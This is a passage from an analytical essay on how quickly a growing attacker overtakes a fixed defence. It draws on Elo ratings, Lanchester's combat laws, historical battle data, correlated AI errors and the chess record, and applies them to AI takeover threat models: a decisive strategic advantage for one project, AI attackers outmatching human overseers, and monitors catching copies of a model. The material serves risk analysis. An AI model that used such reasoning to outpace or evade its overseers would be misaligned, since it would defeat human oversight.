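This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Kokotajlo did not make it, and the ratings are not based on any record of matches. It also assumes that the leading state gained 400 points, but the state must have gained more, because it started below the combined strength of a world that included it. If it started 300 points below, it gained 700 points in 30 years, and the reversal would take 33 years at the industrial pace instead of 57. Most importantly, the opponent is the world as it was 30 years earlier, which is an extreme case of a fixed defence.

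Even so, the ratings show roughly how fast the earlier examples are. At m = 3, an attacker whose strength doubles every six months gains about 720 Elo points a year, about 54 times the industrial pace. The multiple is about 18 at m = 1 and about 180 at m = 10, well outside Christiano's range.

### Leads that shrink as progress speeds up

Kokotajlo later withdrew the essay's main argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), writing, "My original argument was wrong." The retraction covers only the claim that a project would have a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for several years. Kokotajlo still holds that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough during such fast progress, and that leads of this length are reasonably common.

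According to the review, the error was to confuse two measures of a project's lead: how many more secret ideas it has than its rivals, and how long those rivals would need to catch up. Kokotajlo compares two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the car in front stays three seconds ahead. This is what happens if every project keeps all its discoveries secret. If nine tenths of the leader's new ideas instead come from public research, it is as if a strong wind supplied most of the acceleration and pushed both cars equally. The lead still grows slightly in distance but shrinks greatly in time. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead throughout would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century.

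The retraction does not affect the claim about 400 points in 30 years, but it undermines applying that claim to a fixed defence, because the public ideas that strengthen the leader also strengthen everyone else. If ratings rise in proportion to new ideas and nine tenths of those ideas are public, the leader's advantage grows only a tenth as fast as its rating. The 10-to-90 time is then ten times as long, between 6 and 57 years instead of between 0.6 and 6.

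The review did not persuade Kokotajlo that a takeover by one project was implausible. It suggests that a single company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably have enough of a lead to take over. Kokotajlo also admits confusion, because the corrected model fits poorly with history, in which power has often changed hands quickly.

Rivals can also keep up through leaks and spying. The essay notes that Britain tried but failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. But Kokotajlo argued that leaks would not speed up 10 to 100 times along with research, since they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its first atomic bomb.

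A lag of this kind matters more when progress is fast. Suppose that everything the leader discovers reaches its rivals four years later. If both sides gain 13 points a year, the leader is 53 points ahead and has a 58% chance of beating an otherwise equal rival. If progress is ten times faster with the same lag, the leader is 533 points ahead and has a 96% chance. The odds stay constant in each case because both sides grow at the same rate, but the rival's odds are much worse when progress is faster. So if defenders learn about new AI capabilities at a human pace, matching the attacker's growth rate may not be enough to protect them.

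Researchers still disagree about how long such lags will be. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the leading country in AI could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone, without acting aggressively. In the LessWrong discussion of that essay, Kokotajlo disagreed that it would take a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading, and again argued that ideas will leak at the ordinary human pace even if progress is 100 times faster. RAND's 2026 report on early leads in artificial general intelligence describes one view that rivals eventually catch up by investing and imitating, and another that a leader could entrench its position permanently. RAND observes that these debates often rest on competing intuitions.

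The essay also considers whether the other countries or projects could form a coalition to withhold their technology from the leader. Kokotajlo replied that a coalition to share AI research would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because the research depends more on a few talented people talking face to face. The essay adds that a successful coalition would count as one more project, which could gain a decisive advantage. That supports the argument that some project might come to dominate, but it does not help an AI system acting against human wishes, because a dominant coalition of defenders could stop it.

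The effect of a coalition depends on what its members share. In the ratio form, ten equally strong defenders who combine their existing forces multiply their strength by ten at most. Against an attacker that doubles in strength every six months, that tenfold increase delays parity by about 20 months and leaves the 10-to-90 time unchanged. If the defenders also share new research, and their combined strength grows faster as a result, the 10-to-90 time increases.

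## How numbers and repeated rounds make outcomes steeper or flatter

The calculations so far took steepness as given, but it depends partly on how a contest is structured. Luck matters much less in a fight between two thousand people than in a duel. In 1916, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published the best-known equations for fights between groups. Whether or not real battles follow them, they show how the size of each group can affect the outcome.

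### Lanchester's two laws

Suppose that A attackers and D defenders can all see and shoot at one another, and that anyone whose target falls moves on to the next. Let a be the number of defenders that one attacker puts out of action per minute, and d the number of attackers that one defender does. Then

attackers lost per minute = d × D

defenders lost per minute = a × A

a × A² and d × D² therefore shrink at the same rate, so the difference between them stays the same throughout the fight. The side that starts with the larger value wins. If 100 fighters meet 90 equally good ones, the difference is 10,000 − 8,100 = 1,900. When the smaller side has nobody left, the larger side still has √1,900, or about 44, fighters.

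Under this rule, called the square law, a side with twice as many fighters can hold off opponents who are individually four times as effective, because it fires twice as many shots and each of its members receives half as much of the incoming fire. Concentrating forces helps for the same reason. If the 90 fought as two separate groups of 45, one after the other, the 100 would finish with about 77 left instead of 44.

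Lanchester's linear law applies when a side cannot concentrate its fire, either because fighters meet one on one while the rest wait their turn, or because both sides fire blindly into an area, so that a larger force also offers more targets. The quantity a × A − d × D then stays constant, so 100 fighters beat 90 equally effective ones with only ten left. Doubling a side's numbers offsets only a doubling of the other side's individual effectiveness. Liang and Zhong (2025), in *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*, match the linear law to ancient hand-to-hand combat and indirect fire, and the square law to direct fire.

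The exponent in the square law sets the exchange rate between numbers and quality, and so the point at which the two sides are evenly matched. The equations include no randomness, so their steepness is infinite, not 2. The exchange rate also affects timing. Under the square law, an attacker whose fighters double in effectiveness every six months gains on the defender only half as fast as one whose numbers double in the same time.

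### Adding chance

Brown (1963), in *Theory of Combat*, replaced the steady losses with random ones. Let P(x, y) be the first side's chance of winning when it has x fighters left and its opponent has y, and let q be the chance that the next casualty falls on the opponent. Then

P(x, y) = q × P(x, y − 1) + (1 − q) × P(x − 1, y)

A side with no one left has lost, so P(x, 0) is 1 and P(0, y) is 0. Every other value follows from these. Under the linear law, q stays the same throughout the fight. Under the square law it is rx / (rx + y), where r is the effectiveness of one fighter on the first side relative to one on the second.

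Under the square law, if two fighters face one and all three are equally good, the lone fighter has a 2/3 chance of being the first casualty, which would end the fight. Otherwise, one of the pair falls and the fight continues one against one, with even chances. The pair therefore wins with a probability of 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 5/6.

*Discrete Lanchester attrition models* (Hankin, 2024) tabulates the larger fleet's chance of winning in battles between small fleets of warships. Two ships beat one 83% of the time, four beat two 92% of the time, and eight beat four 98% of the time. The ratio is two to one in every case, so the ratio form with a fixed m would give the same chance each time, but here the contest gets steeper as the fleets grow.

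For larger forces there is a simple approximation. Kingman (1999), in *Martingales in the OK Corral*, proved that when m fighters face n equally good ones and both numbers are large, the first side's chance of winning approaches

Φ(√3 × (m − n) / √(m + n))

In this formula, m is a head count, not the steepness. Φ(z) is the chance that a number drawn from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) is below z. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1.28) is 0.9 and Φ(2) is about 0.98.

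The formula is accurate even for small fights. For 12 fighters against 10, it gives the larger side a 0.77 chance of winning. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (Kearney and Martin, 2019) uses a separate, exact formula and gets 0.768. In Lanchester's equations, 100 fighters are certain to beat 90, but here they win only about 90% of the time. With 1,000 fighters against 900, the larger side loses only about once in 28,000 fights.

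The lead needed for a 90% chance of winning shrinks quickly as the forces grow:

| Fighters in total | Split that gives about a 90% chance | Larger side's lead | Steepness of a ratio form with the same odds at that split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54 against 46 | 17% | about 15 |
| 10,000 | 5,037 against 4,963 | 1.5% | about 150 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,370 against 499,630 | 0.15% | about 1,500 |

With a hundred times as many fighters, the effect of luck is only ten times as large, because most of the lucky and unlucky shots cancel out, but a given percentage lead amounts to a hundred times as many fighters. Steepness therefore rises with the square root of the number of fighters, and in contests among many independent units a small percentage lead nearly decides the outcome. If the attacker's numbers doubled every six months against a fixed defence, the 10-to-90 time would be about two and a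 half months with 100 fighters in total, eight days with 10,000, and less than a day with a million.

Luck still decides fights that are nearly even. Williams and McIlroy (1998), in *The OK Corral and the Power of the Law*, calculated how many fighters survive on average when two lines of very poor marksmen shoot at each other until one line is gone. With 8,192 on each side, Lanchester's equations predict no survivors, but the model that includes chance predicts an average of about 904. One side gets ahead by luck, then fires more shots, and its lead grows. With 8,320 against 8,064, the model with chance predicts 2,024 survivors and Lanchester's equations predict 2,048, so luck barely changes the average number of survivors.

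The outcomes of large fights depend steeply on relative strength because many independent chance events add up, and this happens even without concentrated fire. For the linear law, Kearney and Martin's more general formula drops the √3, so a 90% chance of winning takes about 56 against 44, or 5,064 against 4,936. The necessary lead is 1.7 times as large as under the square law, but as the forces grow, it shrinks relative to them at the same rate under both laws. The toy model of random draws stays shallow however many draws there are, because only the highest number counts and the draws aren't added up.

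AI systems are easy to copy, so contests with very large numbers of units are plausible, but Lanchester's equations fit some of them poorly. Liang and Zhong mention network attack and defence among their applications, yet a company that blocks an intrusion doesn't usually destroy any of the attacker's copies. The argument about adding up luck applies more widely, because it requires only many separate results that count towards one outcome.

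### Winning most of the rounds

A linear-law fight between equals works like a match of many rounds. Each duel removes one fighter at random, and the side that runs out first loses. The same arithmetic applies to any contest decided by who wins the most rounds.

If the attacker has a 55% chance of winning each round and the rounds are independent, it wins a majority of 11 rounds about 63% of the time, of 101 rounds about 84%, and of 1,001 rounds more than 99.9%. If its chance per round were 45%, more rounds would lower its chance of winning a majority by the same amount. The same mathematics underlies Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which is about jury votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that if each juror is independently right more than half the time, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict, and its chance approaches certainty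 as it grows.

A match of 101 rounds is more than eight times as steep as a single round. If each round follows the ratio form with a steepness of 1 and the attacker's strength doubles every six months, the attacker's chance of winning rises from 10% to 90% in 38 months for a single round and in a little over four months for the match.

Rounds in real contests are rarely this independent. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, model two players who decide how hard to try before each round. A lucky early win can make an even contest lopsided, because the player who is behind sees little hope and tries less, so the leader wins later rounds more easily. Early luck therefore matters more than late luck, and the outcome of a long match between nearly equal players probably depends less steeply on relative strength than the figure for 101 equal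 rounds implies.

Many attacks on computer systems follow a different rule, under which the attacker needs only one success. The main effect is that the attacker reaches even odds at a lower relative strength. With 100 independent attempts, the attacker has an even chance overall when each attempt has a 0.7% chance of success. The overall chance rises from 10% to 90% as the chance per attempt rises from about 0.1% to 2.3%. That is a rise of 3.1 in log-odds, compared with 4.39 for a single attempt, so the shift from 10% to 90% comes much earlier but takes only about 30% less time. A thousand attempts would bring even odds earlier still but barely change how long the shift takes.

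### Luck that every unit shares

All of this steepening assumes that each unit's luck is independent of the others'. The assumption fails if something affects all the units at once, even if they have no contact with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples for jurors include misleading evidence they all see and a hot courtroom they all sit in.

Suppose that all the defenders run the same software, and that a coin toss before the fight decides whether it contains a flaw the attackers can use. If it does, each attacker is four times as effective as a defender. If it doesn't, each attacker is only a quarter as effective. Under the square law, this is the same as doubling or halving the attackers' numbers. The table compares the attackers' chance of winning with and without the coin toss:

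| Attackers per 100 defenders | Equal fighters, 100 defenders | Equal fighters, 10,000 defenders | Shared flaw decided by coin toss, 10,000 defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 110 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 250 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the shared flaw, the attackers' chance of winning stays at one half from about 50 attackers per 100 defenders to about 200, so they have to quadruple their numbers to go from almost certain defeat to almost certain victory. If their numbers double every six months, that takes about a year. It would still take about a year with a million defenders, because adding fighters does not change the result of the coin toss. Without the coin toss, it would take days or hours.

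A coin has only two sides, so this curve has two steps. Shared luck that varies more finely would smooth the steps into an S-shaped curve. If the shared luck on its own produces the ratio form with a steepness of 3, the whole contest's steepness also approaches 3 as more units join.

Even a little shared luck between rounds limits how much repetition can help the stronger side. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) models a majority vote in which part of each voter's luck comes from a common factor. If an attacker has a 55% chance of winning each round and the common factor accounts for a tenth of the variation in luck, the model gives the attacker at most about a 65% chance of winning the match, however many rounds there are. If the rounds were independent, that chance would pass 65% after about 15 rounds and keep climbing towards certainty.

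Aksu shows that shared luck keeps the favourite's chance of winning short of certainty, however long the match, only if it can sometimes push the favourite's chance in each round below one half. If the side remains the favourite even on its worst days, it will still win a long enough match. A common weakness therefore flattens a contest only if it is serious enough to change who would win.

AI models seem to make many of the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. On the main test, the majority was right 72% of the time, whereas a majority of nine equally accurate but independent judges would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number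 would have been less than one. Kohli estimates that the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and that adding more models of the same kind could never raise this above about 2.6.

Results are similar on other kinds of task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts of 568 events by three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula Kohli used, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people would be equivalent to roughly 2 to 2.5.

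AI systems' errors may become more correlated as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. If this pattern continues, adding different AI systems to either side will steepen a contest less than it would if their errors were independent.

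People make the same mistakes as each other too. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, and the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together 429 times in a million test cases, compared with the 115 expected under independence. Many of the programs had the same error in calculating the smallest circle around three points.

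When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures still fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst trio failed only 419 times. Voting removed the unusual mistakes but not the common ones, so a defender who combines several AI systems gains something, but much less than if the systems failed independently.

None of these experiments measured shared luck in an actual attack, but defenders have good reason to expect it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that the stages of software security protect a system because they are unlikely to fail in the same place, and that this protection weakens if one AI model writes, defends and tests the code. Attackers have the same problem, because a monitor that learns to recognise a trick used by one copy of a model will probably catch ten thousand other copies using it.

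Using different models removes only some of the shared luck. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how communicating AI agents drift towards whatever most of them seem to believe, even if it is wrong. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves that a group of agents can share a risk even if each runs a different model and suffers separate shocks, provided that how they respond to one another varies with their surroundings.

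A flatter curve does not necessarily help the defender. In the coin-toss example, 60 attackers have an even chance against 100 defenders, although they would almost certainly lose without the flaw. The curve is flat only for someone who does not know how the coin landed. An attacker who has privately tested the defenders' software knows whether it has the flaw. For that attacker the contest is as steep as before, with parity at 50 attackers per 100 defenders if the flaw is there and 200 if it is not.

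## What records of battles show about steepness

Under the random version of Lanchester's square law, if two armies of about 21,000 equally good soldiers fight, the side with 1% more men wins about 96% of the time. Armies of roughly that size fought hundreds of battles in early modern Europe, and numbers affected the outcomes far less than the law predicts. Historians have recorded each side's troop numbers and who won, which is enough to estimate steepness directly, at least if strength is measured by head count. Here the attacker is the army that took the offensive.

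### How often attacks succeed

The Dupuy Institute, a US research organisation that compiles data on past battles, published tables to challenge a US Army manual's 2014 statement that defenders have historically had a better than even chance against a force about three times their size. The tables, collected in *The World War I Cases from the Division-level Database*, cover 672 engagements between 1904 and 1991, most of them from the Second World War. A second version leaves out 102 engagements in which the attacker made only a limited effort, such as sending one battalion to probe the enemy line.

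| Attackers per defender | Attacks won, all engagements | Cases | Attacks won, after exclusions | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.99 | 42% | 77 | 52% | 62 |
| 1.00–1.49 | 55% | 150 | 62% | 133 |
| 1.50–1.99 | 59% | 123 | 66% | 108 |
| 2.00–2.49 | 71% | 56 | 80% | 49 |
| 2.50–2.99 | 83% | 53 | 83% | 48 |
| 3.00–3.49 | 69% | 48 | 70% | 40 |
| 3.50–3.98 | 77% | 30 | 76% | 29 |
| 4.06–5.87 | 65% | 66 | 73% | 55 |
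| 6.06–7.90 | 88% | 17 | 88% | 17 |
| 8.20–17.87 | 100% | 22 | 100% | 17 |

Attackers with three times the defenders' numbers won about 70% of the time, so the manual was wrong. Attackers usually won even when the sides were about equal in number.

These figures give a rough value of m. The Institute's rows for all engagements add up to 653 cases instead of 672, so the version with exclusions is safer to use. The calculation compares two of its rows:

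1. With 0.50 to 0.99 attackers per defender, attackers won 52% of the time, which is odds of 0.52/0.48, or 1.08.
2. With 2.50 to 2.99 attackers per defender, they won 83% of the time, which is odds of 0.83/0.17, or 4.88.
3. The odds therefore rose about 4.5 times, while the force ratio rose about 3.7 times, measured from the middle of one row to the middle of the other.
4. In the ratio form, the odds rise by the change in the force ratio raised to the power m, so m = ln 4.5 / ln 3.7, or about 1.15.

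The estimate of m depends heavily on which rows we compare. Going from 1.00–1.49 to 4.06–5.87 attackers per defender is also a roughly fourfold increase, but it gives an m of only 0.4. Fitting the ratio form to every row, with a constant advantage for one side, gives an m of about 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.1. In that fit, the two sides are equally likely to win when there are about 0.7 attackers per defender.

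If m is 0.8, an attacker has to multiply its numbers by about 240 to go from a 10% to a 90% chance of winning. If its numbers doubled every six months, that would take about four years. This is a long extrapolation, though, because the ratio of attackers to defenders was between 0.5 and 6 in more than 90% of the engagements.

*Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes* (Yigit, 2000) reports an even flatter curve in 543 battles from the Thirty Years' War to the Arab–Israeli war of 1973. Attackers won 51% of the time when they had no numerical advantage, and 68% when they had at least three times the defenders' numbers. Those rates imply an m of roughly 0.4. The two collections share many battles, so this result isn't independent confirmation.

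### The same numbers with different armies

The curve looks much steeper in some subsets of the data. In 116 engagements in Western Europe in 1944, attacks failed in all 5 cases where the attackers had about equal numbers or fewer. They failed in 21% of 48 cases where the ratio of attackers to defenders was between 1.15 and 1.88, in 10% of 21 cases between 1.95 and 2.56, and in none of the 42 cases at 2.71 or more. The two middle groups give an m of about 2, and a fit to all four gives between 4 and 5. Only 17 of these attacks failed, so m could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 7, but even the low end is well above 0.8.

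The Institute describes the armies in these engagements as roughly equal in competence. The armies in the American Civil War were also similar, since both sides used the same weapons and many of their officers had trained at West Point. Attackers in that war won 2 of 14 battles when outnumbered and 6 of 9 when they had more than twice the defenders' numbers. In the Institute's full set of 243 battles from 1600 to 1900, by contrast, attackers won 54% when slightly outnumbered and 50% when they had 2.00 to 2.44 times the defenders' numbers.

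Combining different armies hides a lot. The Dupuy Institute's *More Combat Results Tables from War by Numbers* separates the engagements by nationality, which makes it possible to compare attacks at similar force ratios:

| Attacker and opponent | Attackers per defender | Attacks won | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israelis against Arab armies, 1956–1973 | 1.00–1.47 | 90% | 10 |
| Germans against Soviets, 1943 | 1.01–1.49 | 88% | 34 |
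| Western Europe, 1944 | 1.15–1.88 | 79% | 48 |
| British against Germans, Italy, 1943–44 | 1.17–1.41 | 60% | 5 |
| Americans against Germans, Italy, 1943–44 | 1.22–1.49 | 42% | 26 |
| Soviets against Germans, 1943 | 1.01–1.46 | 19% | 21 |

The German and Soviet figures come from the same battlefields and often from the same days. The Institute rates the German units at two or three times the quality of their Soviet opponents, and says the two armies had roughly equivalent weapons. At these force ratios, which army attacked predicts the outcome far better than exactly how many men it had.

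Numbers still mattered within some of these groups. In Italy, Americans won 43% of 56 attacks when they had less than twice the defenders' numbers, and 86% of 14 when they had more. The British results there were less consistent. British forces won 80% of 5 attacks at about 3.6 to one, but only 42% of 12 attacks at more than 4.2 to one.

### Hwang's estimates

The economist Sung-Ha Hwang estimated steepness formally, using a function that contains both the ratio form and the difference form. It appeared first in a dissertation, Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, and then in an article, Hwang (2012), in *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war*. The estimates here are the dissertation's. In this function, the attacker's log-odds are

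k × (A^(1−ρ) − D^(1−ρ)) / (1 − ρ)

When ρ is 0, this expression equals k × (A − D), the difference form. As ρ approaches 1, the expression approaches k × ln(A/D), the ratio form with k in place of m. The value of ρ determines how many soldiers an attacker must add to keep its odds the same when the defender adds one. An attacker with 20,000 soldiers facing 10,000 must add one if ρ is 0, about 1.4 if ρ is 0.5, and two if ρ is 1.

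Hwang estimated the function from 315 battles in a set labelled seventeenth-century, though about a third come from the War of the Spanish Succession, which began in 1701. The average army had 21,035 men. Each battle has one winner and one loser, so Hwang randomly chose which side's result to count. Hwang also allowed for differences between armies and between wars.

The best estimate of ρ was 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22. That is close to the ratio form and more than five standard errors from the difference form. Fitting each form separately also favors the ratio form, under which the recorded outcomes are about 300,000 times as probable as under the difference form. In the ratio form, the estimate of m was 0.70, or 0.80 when Hwang counted both sides' results for every battle. An m of 0.70 gives an army with twice its opponent's numbers a 62% chance of winning.

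For the Second World War, Hwang used 188 observations and estimated m at 3.42, with a standard error of 0.68. At that steepness, a side with twice its opponent's strength wins 91% of the time. An attacker whose strength doubled every six months would go from a 10% to a 90% chance of winning in about 11 months, compared with four and a half years at an m of 0.70. Hwang could not test the difference form for this period because the data gave only the ratio of the two sides' strengths, so the ratio form's better fit has been shown only for the earlier battles.

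Hwang concluded that being slightly stronger than one's opponent gives a great advantage only in the Second World War data. Much of the difference from earlier battles is probably due to a change in how Hwang measured strength, rather than a change in war itself. Hwang used head counts for the earlier battles. For the later ones he used ratios of combat power calculated by Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel, whose method also takes account of weapons and circumstances. The Institute's head counts, most of them from the Second World War, give an m of about 0.8, almost the same as Hwang's figure for the earlier battles.

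An index of combat power can also make a contest look steeper than it was if an analyst chooses the weights for weapons and terrain after seeing who won, because the index will then fit those outcomes too well. Schwartz (1990), in *A Theory and Model for the Planning of Land Combat*, tested a modified version of Dupuy's method, which uses such an index, on 260 battles from 1937 to 1982. It did not predict outcomes to a statistically significant degree. Neither did the ratio of troops or the ratio of artillery pieces, though the ratio of tanks did. The best-fitting model Schwartz listed used the attacker's nationality, whether the attacker achieved surprise, and how well the defender had prepared. Schwartz suspected that nationality stood in for leadership, morale and training, which the database did not measure.

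### Why head counts make battles look less steep

Unmeasured differences in troop quality make the curve look flatter, even if quality is uncorrelated with numbers. Suppose that m is 3 when strength includes quality, and that the attacking troops are equally likely to be twice or half as good as the defenders. With equal numbers, the good attackers win 89% of the time and the poor ones 11%, an average of 50%. With twice the defenders' numbers, the good attackers win 98% of the time and the poor ones 50%, an average of 74%. A historian who has only the head counts would calculate from these averages an m of 1.5 instead of 3.

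Commanders usually know something about their own troops, and this distorts the record further. Suppose they attack only when they have at least an even chance. The poor troops then never attack with equal numbers, so attacks with equal numbers succeed 89% of the time. Both kinds of troops attack with twice the numbers, and those attacks succeed 74% of the time, so having more soldiers appears to make an army more likely to lose.

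The Arab–Israeli wars show a very similar pattern. In the Institute's 51 engagements, attackers won 76% of the time when outnumbered but only 40% of the time when they had four to six times the defenders' numbers. The Israelis made 16 of the 17 outnumbered attacks, while the Arab armies attacked with about four times their opponents' numbers on average. Among the Arab attacks alone, larger numbers helped. None of the 8 attacks at less than 3.5 to one succeeded, but 6 of the 10 at higher ratios did.

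The Institute gives the same explanation for the flat curve from 1600 to 1900, noting that attackers often had advantages in morale, training or position that outweighed their lack of numbers. Yigit points out that a battle usually takes place only if each side thinks it has some chance, because an attacker with no chance stays put and a defender with no chance tries to bring up more troops. The record therefore lacks many of the most one-sided contests, which would show how close to certainty the curve gets.

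Random differences in quality probably can't explain the whole gap between 3.4 and 0.8. To do so, they would typically have to be about eightfold, much larger than the Institute's estimate for the Germans and Soviets. Either commanders' choices explain much of the gap, or 3.4 is too high.

The results also depend on how a win is defined. At Abu Ageila in 1956, the Israelis advanced 15 kilometres, but the Institute counts the battle as an Israeli defeat because the Egyptians delayed them on their way to Suez. It also counts draws as failed attacks, and 22 of the 27 failed German attacks on Soviet forces were draws. Leaving out limited attacks raises the success rate of outnumbered German attacks (at ratios of 0.58 to 0.95 to one) from 47% to 90%.

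### Daily losses and whole wars

Daily records of a single battle avoid some of these problems, because the same two armies fight each other for weeks. Researchers have used them to test Lanchester's laws. These tests concern how fast each side loses soldiers or equipment, so they provide only indirect evidence about steepness.

The square law's best fit is the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports that Engel confirmed the law there in 1954 using 36 days of American troop-strength records, and Samz confirmed it again in 1972 using other records.

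Both laws have fitted larger battles less well. Yigit summarises studies of the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45 and the 1943 battle of Kursk. Bracken found that the linear law best fitted the first ten days in the Ardennes. Fricker then added the rest of the campaign and the air sorties, and concluded in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) that neither law fitted. For Kursk, Clemens also rejected both laws and got a better fit from a logarithmic law, under which a side's losses depend on its own size instead of the enemy's.

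Even the better-fitting laws leave much of the variation in losses unexplained. When Thomas Lucas and John Dinges counted only the forces fighting each day at Kursk, the linear law explained 62% of it, the logarithmic law 54% and the square law 29%. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, combined troops, armoured vehicles and artillery into one measure of strength and could explain only about 30% of the variation in the Ardennes.

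A poor fit between Lanchester's model and battle data might partly reflect which battles are well recorded. *Lanchester combat models* argues that the continuous slaughter Lanchester described leaves little opportunity to keep good records, and that well-recorded battles tend to be a series of small engagements. Hartley and Helmbold's study of the Inchon–Seoul campaign in Korea fits this explanation. According to Yigit, they found that the square law with constant coefficients did not fit the campaign as a whole, but fit better when the campaign was treated as three separate battles. However, a model with constant losses within each battle fit just as well, so the study gives the square law little support.

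Whole wars are even harder to use, because each has only one winner. *On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare* (Vandenbroucke, 2024) applied a model of attrition to the Pacific War and closely reproduced the tonnage of ships that each side lost. This is good evidence that resources drive destruction, but we can't tell from one war how much the chance of victory would have changed if Japan had built 10% more ships. The model also distinguishes wars that end because one side can no longer fight from wars that end because one side quits, so a side's willingness to continue may matter as much as its remaining strength.

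### From armies to AI

The values of m from these battles don't transfer to AI, but estimates for AI can mislead for the same reasons. The number of AI agents, or the computing power behind them, is much like a head count. If researchers relate the success of AI attacks to either measure while the skill of the models varies, they will probably find a shallow curve, even if outcomes depend steeply on skill and numbers combined.

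Records of cyberattacks have the same selection problem, because people who use AI to attack choose their targets. If better AI leads them to try harder targets, their overall success rate could stay level even as the odds against any one target reverse. Defenders can avoid this problem by running trials in which they fix the target and the timing of the attack.

Both sides in these battles were human, so they differed less in quality than an AI system and its human overseers might. The nearest military example of a very large gap in quality is the 1991 Gulf War. American, British and French forces won all 11 of their attacks in the Institute's data, with between 0.64 and 3.26 times the Iraqis' numbers. Iraqi forces lost all 4 of their own attacks, including one in which they outnumbered the defenders three to one. If AI attackers ever had a comparable advantage in skill, tripling the number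 of human overseers might make almost no difference to who won.

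## Human players against machines in chess and Go

Board games are the clearest available record of an improving attacker, here the machine, against a nearly fixed defender. Chess and Go ratings measure little except skill, whereas records of battles rarely measure how good each army was. While programs went from beginner level to far beyond any person over several decades, the best human players hardly improved. Garry Kasparov's chess rating peaked at 2851 in 1999, and the highest since then is Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) suggests that the record would probably be lower if top players had not been able to learn from machines.

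### The slow reversal in chess

From 1984 to 2023, the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated chess programs, or engines, by playing them against one another. Our World in Data (2024) uses these records for its yearly series of the best engine's rating. The top rating rose from 1631 at the end of 1984 to 2902 at the end of 2006, or about 58 points a year. According to AI Impacts, the best engine's rating first passed the best human's in 2006. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the growth as linear and finds no jump equal to ten years of progress. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress and came partly from faster computers.

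At this pace, a program would need 13 years to gain the 763 points between a 10% and a 90% expected score. The ratings on the list imply a slightly shorter time. Against an opponent who stayed at Kasparov's 2851, the top program's expected score would have risen from about 10% at the end of 1998 to 90% at the end of 2008.

Matches between machines and strong players give a separate check. A draw counts as half a point:

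| Year | Contest | Machines' score |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Kasparov against 32 computers at once | 0 of 32 |
| 1989 | Harvard Cup, four grandmasters against four programs | 2½ of 16 (16%) |
| 1995 | Harvard Cup, six against six | 12½ of 36 (35%) |
| 1996 | Deep Blue against Kasparov | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| 1997 | Deep Blue against Kasparov | 3½ of 6 (58%) |
| 2002–03 | Three matches against Kasparov or Vladimir Kramnik | 9 of 18 (50%) |
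| 2004–05 | Two team matches in Bilbao | 16½ of 24 (69%) |
| 2005 | Hydra against Michael Adams | 5½ of 6 (92%) |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz against Kramnik | 4 of 6 (67%) |

Machines scored 72% across the matches of 2004 to 2006. Their odds had risen about 14-fold since the 1989 Harvard Cup. At that rate, moving from a 10% score to a 90% score, an 81-fold rise in odds, would take about 27 years, twice as long as the ratings imply.

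Part of the gap is probably an artefact. The machines' later opponents were mostly stronger than the American grandmasters of 1989, so the scores understate how much the machines improved. The best early machines also ran on custom hardware that put them well ahead of the commercial programs on the Swedish list, so they needed to improve less to reach the level of later machines. The ratings may also overstate progress, since a program can gain more against other programs than against people.

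For almost ten years, either side could win a chess game between a top human player and a top program. In February 1996, Kasparov became the first reigning world champion to lose a game to a computer at normal tournament speed. The last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions came in November 2005. Deep Blue's match victory in 1997 fell within this period, and AI Impacts points out that it does not show that Deep Blue had the higher rating. Six games are too few, and top players were still drawing matches with other programs six years later.

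### The fast reversal in Go

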